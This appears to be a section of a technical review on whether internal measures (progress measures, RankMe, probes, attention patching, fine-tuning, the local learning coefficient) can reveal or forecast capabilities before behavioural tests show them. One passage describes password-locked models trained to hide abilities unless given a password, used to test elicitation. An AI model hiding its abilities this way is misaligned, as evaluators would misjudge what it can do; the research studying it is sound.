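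Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their seed. All of them learned the cosine algorithm, but each used a different combination of three or four key frequencies. One used 40, 44 and 53, none of which appear in the original network, so restricted loss computed with the original five frequencies would have been of little use for studying that run.

A footnote in the paper goes some way towards solving this. The researchers also computed excluded loss separately for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and took the highest value. This requires no knowledge of which frequencies the network will end up using, and they found that the curves looked broadly similar. Someone who had analysed one run could therefore have applied this version to a new run while it was still training. They would still have to know that the network was going to use cosines, which they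 could learn only from an earlier run or from theory. (The LLC avoids this requirement, as it needs no known algorithm.)

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) addresses the worry that such measures work for only one task by extending restricted and excluded loss to group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. It finds the same three phases, although some runs show further abrupt changes. The measures therefore carry over to closely related problems, as long as someone first works out the general algorithm.

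Even the version without chosen frequencies does not predict when accuracy will rise. All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times in each. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had no general way to predict when the transition would happen, and they left that to future work. Their paper does not support the claim in the Bau Lab's course notes that tracking the two circuits made it possible to predict grokking 2,000 epochs early.

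The account of grokking as a competition between two solutions has led to successful predictions of another kind. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues predicted and then confirmed "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on a smaller dataset. This supports the account, but the account could be right and still be too imprecise to predict when grokking will happen.

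### Representation geometry before hard tasks

A measure that didn't depend on any particular algorithm would be more useful. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tests one candidate, RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which estimates how many dimensions a network's activations occupy. Billa, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, collected final-layer activations on 200 examples of a task and computed their singular values, which measure how far the activations spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If $p_i$ is the $i$th singular value divided by the sum of them all, then

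$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Activations spread equally over ten directions give a value of 10. If there are two directions and one has 90% of the total, the value is about 1.4.

Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. A network counted as having acquired a task once its accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. In every network, RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and later recovered. For the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), accuracy reached this threshold only after RankMe's low point. At the medium difficulty level, this held in all 54 cases, covering three tasks, six sizes and three seeds. The networks learned easy tasks such as copying and sorting so early that RankMe's low point did not consistently come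 first.

In the main runs, the networks acquired the hard tasks at medium difficulty between steps 2,600 and 6,900, some 1,600 to 6,700 steps after the collapse. In public checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B, Billa found no lead on seven ordinary benchmarks. After screening seven more, Billa found a logical deduction task on which the model scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. RankMe reached its lowest value at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, giving a lead of roughly 49,000 steps.

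These figures mostly reflect how late the abilities arrived. RankMe collapsed at about the same time for easy and hard tasks, so the collapse had to come before any ability that took thousands of steps to learn. Other early events would also come first. For example, Billa raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, and this warm-up ended before the model learned any of the hard tasks at medium difficulty. The 49,000 steps are the interval between RankMe's recovery and the checkpoint where the model scored 24%.

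RankMe also gave a false alarm. On the same logical deduction task, the smaller Pythia-410M showed a very similar collapse and recovery, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. In the main experiment, the smallest network never passed the hardest multiplication task. Billa left that case out when calculating how often the signal came first, so the rate covers only abilities that eventually appeared and doesn't measure how often the signal occurs without one. Billa writes that RankMe shows whether an ability is coming, though not when it will arrive relative to others. The Pythia-410M result contradicts the first part.

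The lowest value may still contain information about the task. For modular arithmetic it was about 2 in networks of every size, and Billa suggests this is because the task fits on a circle, which spans two dimensions. That explanation is doubtful because the networks reached this value thousands of steps before they could do medium or hard modular arithmetic, and the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used three to five circles.

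### Whether the probability of the right answer moved first

Billa recorded log-probabilities as well as accuracy, so RankMe can be compared directly with a graded behavioural score. The table gives the share of hard-task cases in which RankMe reached its low point before the model reached the score in each column. In the middle three columns, the score is how far the log-probability of the right answer had moved from its initial value towards its final one.

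| Parameters | 25% of the way | 50% of the way | 75% of the way | 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 89% |

(The two figures of 89% in the last column conflict with the claim of a perfect record. They probably include the lowest difficulty level, which the larger networks learned very early.)

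The log-probability had always moved a quarter of the way to its final value before RankMe reached its low point. In the three larger networks, it had usually moved halfway. RankMe therefore gives little or no advance warning compared with log-probability, the most sensitive behavioural check in the study.

Billa replies that accuracy is still between 0% and 15% when the log-probability reaches halfway, so the model cannot yet do the task. The early improvement may also have little to do with arithmetic. The networks had a vocabulary of 41 characters, so a network that learned only that answers consist of digits, and guessed evenly among the ten, would raise the log-probability of the right character from −3.7 to −2.3, which is 38% of the way to zero. This is a reason to distrust early changes in log-probability as signs of a particular ability, and it applies at least as strongly to RankMe,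 which collapses on every task at about the same time.

Billa also tested four other internal measures on the smallest network. Two changed before the network learned each hard task, but they fluctuated too much between checkpoints to be useful. A third changed first in only three of eight cases, and the fourth, the LLC, showed no distinct change beforehand. Billa also froze one layer of this network for the first 1,000 steps to see whether the collapse affected later learning. Freezing the output layer delayed learning of the hardest addition task by 14,000 steps in one run, but the pattern did not repeat reliably with another seed.

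### Information that outputs do not yet show

Linear probes provide more promising evidence. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the right answer, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds while the network still answers wrongly, the activations contain information that the outputs do not show.

Billa found many such cases, but the comparison favours the probes. The networks had to get the whole answer right, while the probes were scored one character at a time. On two-digit addition, for example, the smallest network got 43% of answers right and its probe got 75% of characters right. If the answer has three digits and the probe's errors are independent, the probe would get all three right only 42% of the time. Some probes also did well on networks with random weights, because a probe can learn part of a task on its own.

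He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, make a more careful comparison that focuses on the readout, the final set of weights that turns a model's last activations into a score for each token. These weights also have to be learned during training. After 1,000 steps, Pythia-1B completed "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the researchers applied the readout from the end of training to the same activations, the preferred word was "are". The activations already distinguished singular from plural subjects, but the readout at that step did not yet use this information correctly.

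The researchers tested their probes and the model on the same kind of choice between two answers, so differences in answer length could not produce the gap. They also ran probes on the untrained model, on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed below 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In models with 31 million parameters, He and colleagues then changed only the readout's learning rate. A higher rate closed the gap between probe and output sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that when an ability appears in a model's outputs can partly depend on how fast the readout learns.

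This is a stronger case against relying on outputs than RankMe provides, because even the relative probability of the right word is wrong. But it applies mainly to the first few percent of training, and swapping in the final readout again requires a finished model. A probe doesn't need a finished model, but, like a behavioural check, it requires someone to decide what to look for and supply labelled examples.

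A successful probe shows that information is present, but *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) points out that this does not show that the model uses it. Testing whether it does requires intervening on the model, for example by patching attention patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one.

### Signals fixed before the run

The most convincing evidence for early warning would be a signal that is defined in advance, tested on unseen runs, and more accurate than a simple forecast from the average of earlier runs. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), nine runs with the same weight decay grokked after 3,398 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 361. Guessing the average would usually have been right to within about 11%, with no need to look inside the network. The paper proposes a detector for grokking,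 but it discloses that the step count separating grokking from early generalisation was chosen after seeing the data. The two groups were well apart, so this may not matter much for those runs, but it means that the results are not a test on unseen data.

Studies disagree somewhat about which internal signals change first. *ILDR* (2026) states that the overall size of the weights typically changes at or after the grokking transition, which limits its use as a warning. It proposes measuring how cleanly the activations separate different answers instead. But in the modular addition network, the sum of squared weights began to fall during circuit formation, thousands of epochs before test loss did. The steepest fall came with the transition, so a detector that waits for a large change would still be late.

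*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It uses tasks such as translating simple commands into sequences of actions. Its warning starts when a measure of the loss landscape exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum. This rule comes from a previous paper by Xu, so nobody could have tuned it to the new runs after seeing the results.

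*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is the most direct attempt at forecasting. It reports advance predictions for individual seeds, with a stated range of error. It also controls the rate of false alarms and includes a blind test with preregistered rules. This kind of evidence, which the earlier studies lack, suggests that forecasting is possible in at least some small-model settings.

The same work gives reasons for caution. One of its own signals, which required no labelled examples, looked promising at first but failed a confirmation test. The work also reports that five Pythia models acquired the induction circuit at the same token count, in line with earlier work by Aoyama and Wilcox that predicts the timing from batch size, text length and word-pair statistics. For those models, the number of training tokens already predicts when the circuit appears, so an internal signal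 adds little. Differences between seeds are a better target, since the training settings cannot explain them.

One baseline for comparison is a method by Notsawo and colleagues that uses oscillations early in a network's loss curve to predict whether it will grok. Loss is a behavioural measure, so successfully forecasting grokking does not necessarily require access to the network's internals.

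## Bringing out an ability at an earlier checkpoint

When He and colleagues applied the readout from the end of training to an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B, the checkpoint's preferred answer changed from the wrong word to the right one. Other researchers have done something similar with whole abilities, giving help to a checkpoint that fails an ordinary test and seeing whether it then passes. A pass might mean that the checkpoint already had the ability and the ordinary test missed it, or that the help supplied the missing part.

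### The same ability in ten seeds

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did the most detailed work of this kind on language models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used public checkpoints of Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size has ten training runs with different seeds, and each run has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

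The researchers tested each ability with a single prompt that has one correct next token. For copying, the prompt contains the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and the correct next token is 9. The other three tasks were completing a split word that had appeared earlier ("atten" and then "tion"), continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people named in a sentence receives something. The researchers counted a model as having an ability if the correct token was its most likely prediction at the end of training. The ability's emergence point is the first checkpoint at which the correct token is the most likely prediction.

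Models of the same size learned to copy at very different times. Some of the smaller ones never learned, but all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, and larger models learned earlier on average. Anyone could have found this by testing checkpoints from several seeds. A researcher with one unlucky run of a smaller model might have concluded that models of that size can't copy.

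The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints, so the change was not sudden merely because of the pass mark. But different prompts for the same task gave different emergence points. Each emergence point therefore shows when a model began to answer one prompt correctly, rather than when it learned to copy in general.

The researchers found each date by binary search, which needs about eight evaluations instead of 154. Binary search works only if a model that gets the answer right never goes back to getting it wrong. They report checking this for their models, but the method would have failed badly on the swings in OLMo-3. Their definition also counts an ability that appeared and then vanished as one the model never learned.

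### Patching attention from the next checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then asked what had changed between the first successful checkpoint and the one just before it. They used a form of activation patching that replaces only the attention shares:

1. Run the later checkpoint on the prompt and record the attention shares of every head.
2. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but give one head the shares recorded from the later checkpoint. The head still averages its own value vectors, and all the weights remain those of the earlier checkpoint.
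3. Note how much the probability of the right token rises, then repeat this for each of the other heads.
4. Discard "attention sinks", which here means heads whose attention to the first token increased at every position between the two checkpoints.
5. Rank the remaining heads by their effect and patch up to 16 of the top ones together.

If $S$ holds a head's attention shares and $V$ its value vectors, the patch changes the head's output from $SV$ to $S'V$, where $S'$ comes from the later checkpoint.

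Patching more heads raised the probability further. With 16 heads patched, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints and could give the right answer. The paper plots the recovery for its examples but gives no overall percentage. In the copying task, two of the selected heads had gone from spreading their attention almost evenly to forming the two parts of an induction circuit.

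The experiment brings the ability forward by only one checkpoint, usually 1,000 steps out of 143,000, so it gives no sign that the ability had been hidden for long. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the combined effect, which makes a large effect more likely. Patching 16 heads chosen at random would show how much of the recovery depends on choosing the right ones.

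Step 4 also affects the conclusion, because the researchers removed many of the heads with the largest effects, which were sinks, to focus on heads with interpretable patterns. For the 410-million-parameter model, their figures imply that between about 120 and 270 of its 384 heads remained, depending on the seed. This selection partly explains the finding that emergence coincides with interpretable attention patterns.

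There is better evidence that the selected heads do similar work on different prompts. In seven runs of the largest model, the researchers compared the top 16 heads for pairs of copying prompts. Each pair of lists had two to ten heads in common, about six on average, whereas random lists would share one or two. But most of the heads on a typical list were still specific to one prompt.

The patch helps the earlier checkpoint a great deal. If a head in the later checkpoint puts most of its attention on the first 9, its attention pattern already gives the position of the answer, and the earlier checkpoint only has to copy the token there. It could evidently do this, but it couldn't find the position without help. Patching therefore shows which part of the ability was already in place and which was missing, which an ordinary test of copying would not do. Patching doesn't show that the earlier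 checkpoint could already copy a sequence.

### Supplying the pattern from the start of training

Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks because, unlike with ordinary text, they knew in advance which attention pattern the model ought to learn. In one of these, the linear-map task, the network reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each output bit is the sum, modulo 2, of three particular input bits, so the task amounts to 16 sparse parity problems at once.

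A one-layer network with eight heads learned this in jumps, with long plateaus in the loss between them. Each jump came when the network learned which inputs mattered for one output bit. In one jump, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from attending almost evenly to attending to the right positions for that bit.

The researchers then repeated the training with a bias towards the right positions:

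$$a_{ij} \propto \exp\big(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + c\,A_{ij}\big)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if output $i$ depends on input $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $c$ sets the strength of the bias. If $c$ were 3 and the scores were otherwise equal, each correct position would get about 20 times as much attention as an incorrect one. The three correct positions would then get 82% of the attention to the input bits.

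With the bias, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight of the 16 inputs, the ordinary network had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, while the one with the bias finished learning in fewer than 1,000.

The number of possible patterns helps explain the difference. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs from 16, and 12,870 ways to choose eight. The bias removes this search and leaves only the addition modulo 2 to learn, which is much easier. With 32 inputs, ordinary networks learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single input or on all of them.

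This is strong evidence that finding the attention pattern was the bottleneck in this task. Language may be different because an induction circuit has to attend to a different place in each text, and the researchers acknowledge that this could matter for such patterns. A network with random weights can't do the linear-map task at all, yet it learns quickly once it is given the attention pattern. Succeeding with that kind of help, as in the patching experiment, is therefore weak evidence that a network already had the ability.

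### Images that ordinary prompts could not produce

An earlier study gives better evidence that an ability was present before ordinary prompts could bring it out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. These are not language transformers. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, a combination missing from the training data. The prompts were numbers for colour and size rather than words.

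With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and the others failed. Two other methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. The first changed the internal vector $h$ that the network computes from the prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\, h_{\text{large}}$$

This adds more of the direction for "blue" and takes away some of the direction for "large". In the second method, overprompting, the researchers asked for a stronger blue than usual. For example, they changed the red, green and blue values in the prompt from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

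Park and colleagues tried four values each of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and they reported the best result from five strengths of blue, while ordinary prompting allowed only one attempt. But the same search failed before about step 6,000, so the extra attempts cannot fully explain why these methods succeeded earlier than prompting. Neither method took anything from a later checkpoint, since the directions for "blue" and "large" came from the network's own processing of prompts. In that respect, this evidence is stronger than the evidence from attention patching.

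They also tried replacing the part of the network that processes the prompt with the version from the last checkpoint. For some seeds, this worked at about the same point in training as the other two methods, but for others it did not. In some runs, therefore, the network may mainly be learning to read the prompt late in training, while in the rest late training may involve more than that.

The gap can be long. In an experiment with photographs of faces, the training images included men with and without hats but no women with hats. Changing the internal vector began to produce women with hats at around step 500,000, but ordinary prompts still did not do so reliably after 2 million steps.

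However, intervening on a model's internal values does not always reveal an ability earlier than prompting does. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make checkpoints of the language model CrystalCoder produce angry text by adding an "anger" direction to their activations. This had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could express anger in response to a prompt before then. The main experiments used the same strength at every checkpoint, and a strength that suits late checkpoints may not suit earlier ones. Still, someone who relied on this intervention alone would have dated the ability too late.

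Overprompting is a behavioural check because it changes only the input. It brought out the ability at about the same point in training as the internal intervention did, so someone with better prompts could have found that point without access to the network's internals. The internal intervention mainly confirms the result by a different method.

### Forecasting with fine-tuning

Sceptics also use fine-tuning, which can help to predict when an ability will appear. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* tests this on intermediate checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, all much larger than the models that count as small here. The four tasks include school mathematics problems (GSM8K), a multiple-choice exam (MMLU) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). Given only a prompt with a few worked examples, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints did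 little or no better than chance.

After fine-tuning on a task, models began to beat chance at an earlier stage of training, and more fine-tuning data moved this point earlier still. The researchers described the relation with a formula:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $E$ is the pretraining loss at which performance starts to rise. They fitted $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. To predict the emergence point without fine-tuning, they then set $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. On all four tasks the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss, which they knew from the larger models.

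They also left out the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could predict. On MMLU, the first models to show the ability with ordinary prompts had used 4.3 times as much training compute as the best model that the forecast required. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, but only 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

The researchers compared alternative formulas on the same four tasks, so these were not blind forecasts. The results can also depend heavily on which data go into the fit. The error on CoLA rose from 0.06 to 0.63 when the two smallest fine-tuning sets were left out. Even so, the method uses only checkpoints that fail or nearly fail the ordinary test, and it needs no measurements from inside the network. Most progress measures found by studying small transformers do not provide a comparable forecast.

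Developers also fine-tune checkpoints just to compare them. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search, describes briefly fine-tuning successive checkpoints on the same data before testing them. Between the end of general pretraining and the end of the next stage, the score on a mathematics test rose from 36% to 74%. The last checkpoint went through the fine-tuning data three times and the others twice, so some of the gain may come from the extra pass. The report keeps these results separate from direct tests of the same model.

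### Eliciting and teaching

Fine-tuning could help a checkpoint pass a test either by eliciting an ability the checkpoint already had or by teaching it that ability. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* leaves open whether fine-tuning brings out something latent or speeds up a change that was still under way.

One of its experiments on MMLU bears on this. The researchers tried prefix tuning, which leaves the weights alone and learns a few vectors to put in front of the prompt. It improved models that could already do the task but did not make the ability appear any earlier. A very restricted kind of weight change, rank-1 LoRA, moved the emergence point about as far as full fine-tuning did. So the weights may have to change, but the change can be quite simple. (Larger versions of prefix tuning trained unstably, so this may not have been a fair test of what prompts can do.)

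Whether this counts as eliciting depends on the definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. By that standard, the checkpoints that improved only after a weight update lacked the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* treats fine-tuning as a way to elicit abilities. It reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between pretrained and fine-tuned models. It seems odd to call an ability absent when such a small change brings out that much of it.

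A measure of how much a model has to learn would avoid drawing the line by method. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose one:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on the $i$th fine-tuning example just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on unseen examples. If the logarithms are base 2, the total is in bits. It measures the useful information the model has taken from the fine-tuning data.

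Suppose two models start by guessing on a yes-or-no task, which gives a loss of 1 bit per example, and both end with a loss of 0.1. One reaches 0.1 after five examples, so its excess description length is 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its excess description length is about 450 bits. Both have the same loss before and after training, but the first model needed far less information. If the labels were random, neither model would improve on unseen examples, and the excess description length would be close to zero.

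*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models. It reports that when fine-tuning elicits an ability rather than teaching it, a few bits, often from a single example, can be enough to reach a large share of the model's best performance.

A low total doesn't prove that the ability was already there, because some things are easy to teach. A model that has the two labels the wrong way round needs only one bit to correct this, and a simple new rule may also take very few. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule. The total also depends on the training procedure, including how fast the weights change. The measure is probably best understood as the number of bits needed to get from a given checkpoint to the ability. This matters for safety because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, people with few resources may be able to bring out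 an ability that needs little data and compute.

The small size of a fine-tuning set is even weaker evidence that a model already had an ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that reasoned much better after fine-tuning on 1,000 samples, and concludes that the samples taught it to lay out reasoning it could already do. This may be right, but 1,000 long solutions can contain a lot of information, so they may also have taught the model new reasoning.

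### Controls that separate the two explanations

Giving the same help to much weaker checkpoints is a useful control for the other methods as well as for fine-tuning.

| Method | What the researchers add | Does the same help fail on weaker checkpoints? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patching (Baherwani and colleagues) | A later checkpoint's attention on the same prompt | Tried only on the checkpoint just before |
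| Changing the internal vector (Park and colleagues) | More or less of two directions the network already has | Yes, before about step 6,000 |
| Overprompting (Park and colleagues) | A more extreme prompt | Yes, before about step 6,000 |
| Fine-tuning (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*) | Labelled examples and changes to the weights | Yes on MMLU and GSM8K, but not on CoLA with all the data |

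On MMLU and GSM8K, the weakest checkpoints stayed near chance after fine-tuning, so the examples alone were not enough and earlier training had contributed something. On CoLA, fine-tuning on the full set of examples moved the emergence point earlier than every checkpoint in the study, so it may have taught the task itself. For attention patching, the same control would be to patch into checkpoints 10,000 or 50,000 steps earlier, which would show how long the other components the ability needs had been in place.

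Another control is to fine-tune the model without showing it some of the facts it is supposed to know already. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes models that learned facts about a set of subjects but performed poorly when they had to use those facts in prompts made up of examples. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on such prompts for half of the subjects, it succeeded on the other half. Fine-tuning couldn't have taught the facts about subjects that it left out, so the model must have known them already. Fine-tuning therefore elicited those facts, but it may well have taught the model the skill of recalling them on request.

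Researchers can also start with an ability they know is present. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* uses language models trained to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contains a password, then examines when fine-tuning brings them out. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compares several elicitation techniques on such models. These models are useful for checking whether a technique misses abilities that are there, but less useful for checking whether it creates them. A deliberately hidden ability may also differ from one that is half-formed partway through training.

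A further control for attention patching would take the attention pattern from a prompt of the same length whose answer is at a different position. If the earlier checkpoint then copied whatever token its own prompt had at that position, this would confirm that the patch works by directing attention to a position.

Much of this work therefore supports a modified version of the sceptic's view. Overprompting and fine-tuning are better behavioural checks than ordinary prompts, and a failure under ordinary prompts means little until both have been tried. Attention patching can show which part of the mechanism was missing just before the first successful checkpoint, but it needs that checkpoint, so it cannot give early warning.

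## Detecting changes without naming an ability in advance

Patching and fine-tuning both start from an already named ability, such as copying a sequence. Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) for any checkpoint without naming an ability, using the ordinary training loss at nearby weights. They can then look for points in training where the LLC changes direction and work out afterwards what happened there.

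### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Take a checkpoint at a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of it. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)^{m-1}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a second geometric quantity that equals 1 in simple cases. For a single weight $w$, halving $\varepsilon$ shrinks the low-loss range to 71% of its length when the loss is $w^2$ (an LLC of 1/2) and to 84% when it is $w^4$ (an LLC of 1/4).

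When the loss is a sum of separate terms like these, their LLCs add up, so a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has an LLC of 1. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. Steepness doesn't affect the LLC. The low-loss stretch for $100w^2$ is one tenth as wide as the one for $w^2$, but both shrink at the same rate, so both losses have an LLC of 1/2.

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in millions of dimensions. The usual estimator samples weights near the checkpoint $w^*$ and compares their average loss with the checkpoint's own:

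$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\big)$$

In this formula, $\ell$ is the average loss on $n$ examples. The sampler picks each setting $w$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-n\beta\,\ell(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2)$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly it favours a low loss and $\gamma$ controls how close it stays to the checkpoint. The one-weight examples show why this works. If $\gamma$ is negligible, the sampled weights have an average loss of $1/(2n\beta)$ when the loss is $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ when it is $w^4$, so multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 and 1/4.

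Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied this estimator throughout the training of two small transformers. The paper is a revised version of the study that Järviniemi's dialogue cited. Their sampler takes gradient descent steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. For the language model, they ran it 20 times from each checkpoint, for 200 steps each. All the checkpoints together took about 200 hours on one A100 GPU, though a less intensive version needed only about two hours of specialised hardware per training run. Even that is far more computation than running a few tests requires.

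The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, so the estimator also assumes that the model is at one, but a model partway through training generally is not. The sampler could move to weights with lower loss, which would make the estimate too low. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates when they kept the sampler close enough to the checkpoint, but they describe why this works as an open problem. The true LLC of a transformer is also unknown, so nobody can check the estimates against it. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) have more confidence in which of two estimates is larger than in the values themselves.

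### Dividing training into stages

The reason for expecting stages comes from Bayesian learning. A region of weights becomes more probable as its free energy falls, and for a large number of examples $n$ the free energy is roughly

$$F_n \approx n\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. With 10,000 examples, the first has the lower free energy, 5,092 against 5,176. Beyond around 20,000 examples, the second has the lower free energy, because the difference in loss counts for more as the data grow. Bayesian learning then switches fairly suddenly from the simpler solution to the more accurate one.

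Gradient descent works differently, so Hoogland and colleagues use this only as an analogy. They put stage boundaries where the LLC curve levels off. To find these points, they smooth the curve and look for places where its slope against the logarithm of the training step is zero or close to it. The boundaries therefore depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how close to zero counts as level. Once the researchers have chosen these settings, the procedure requires no further judgement.

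### Five stages in a small language model

The language model had about 3 million parameters in two layers of attention heads. Hoogland and colleagues trained it on ordinary text and, after dividing the run into stages, searched for changes that coincided with them:

| Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It starts to use position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
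| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads complete the induction circuit, and in-context learning appears |
| From 17,000 | No significant change |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. The improvement during training is easy to see in individual texts. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, for example, the model got better at completing the name "Dursley" when it appeared again.

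The first four stages appeared in all five seeds. In three seeds the last stage split in two, but late LLC estimates are noisy, and the researchers drew no conclusions from these possible subdivisions.

One of their results concerns the induction circuit before it works. During the second stage, the later head's key weights began to read from the same directions in the activations that the earlier head writes to. The researchers measured this with a composition score:

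$$\frac{\|W_{\text{read}}\,W_{\text{write}}\|}{\|W_{\text{read}}\|\,\|W_{\text{write}}\|}$$

The paper concludes that the foundations of the induction circuit were in place before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. This can only apply to changes related to that circuit, since the model was learning many common sequences at the time. The paper also reports a slight rise in attention to the previous token during the same stage, so the attention patterns may have changed somewhat.

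If the result holds, it shows internal structure forming before a test could detect the finished ability. But it came from the composition score rather than the LLC, and the researchers chose the heads because they knew which ones would later form the circuit. They plot few other heads for comparison, so it is unclear whether someone watching every pair during training would have identified the right pairs.

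The third stage is harder to explain. The LLC falls between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which suggests that the model becomes simpler just as it begins to build the induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible, but leave the question open. A one-layer model, which cannot build this two-layer circuit, showed a similar fall between steps 400 and 900. A noticeable bump in the loss followed in both models, so the loss alone would also have given researchers a reason to examine this part of training.

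### A regression model that became more fragile

The second transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned a different task. Each sequence has its own hidden rule, a vector $t$, and consists of pairs $(x, y)$ in which $y$ equals $t \cdot x$ plus noise. The model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. Because the rule changes with every sequence, the model can predict well only by using the earlier pairs.

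| Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | The model ignores the earlier pairs and predicts values near zero |
| 1,000–40,000 | It learns to use the earlier pairs |
| 40,000–126,000 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in the last normalisation layer shrink to zero |
| 126,000–320,000 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
| From 320,000 | No significant change |

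Predicting zero is the best strategy for a model that ignores the earlier pairs, because the hidden rules average out to zero. Training went through the same five stages with all five seeds, with very little variation.

The LLC falls during the third and fourth stages while performance on ordinary sequences keeps improving. Over the same period, the model becomes less accurate on inputs with more than about three times the usual variance. The main text attributes this decline to both stages, but an appendix places it between steps 75,000 and 130,000, almost entirely within the third. The evidence for a distinct fourth stage therefore comes mainly from the weights.

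The shrinking weights may help explain why the LLC falls. A normalisation layer rescales the activations and multiplies each by a learned weight. If that weight is zero, later weights that act only on this activation can take any value without changing the output. Each weight freed like this can lower the LLC by 0.5. The normalisation weights shrank without weight decay or any other explicit pressure towards small weights. Hoogland and colleagues call the explanation partial because it requires weights of exactly zero, and many were only close to zero.

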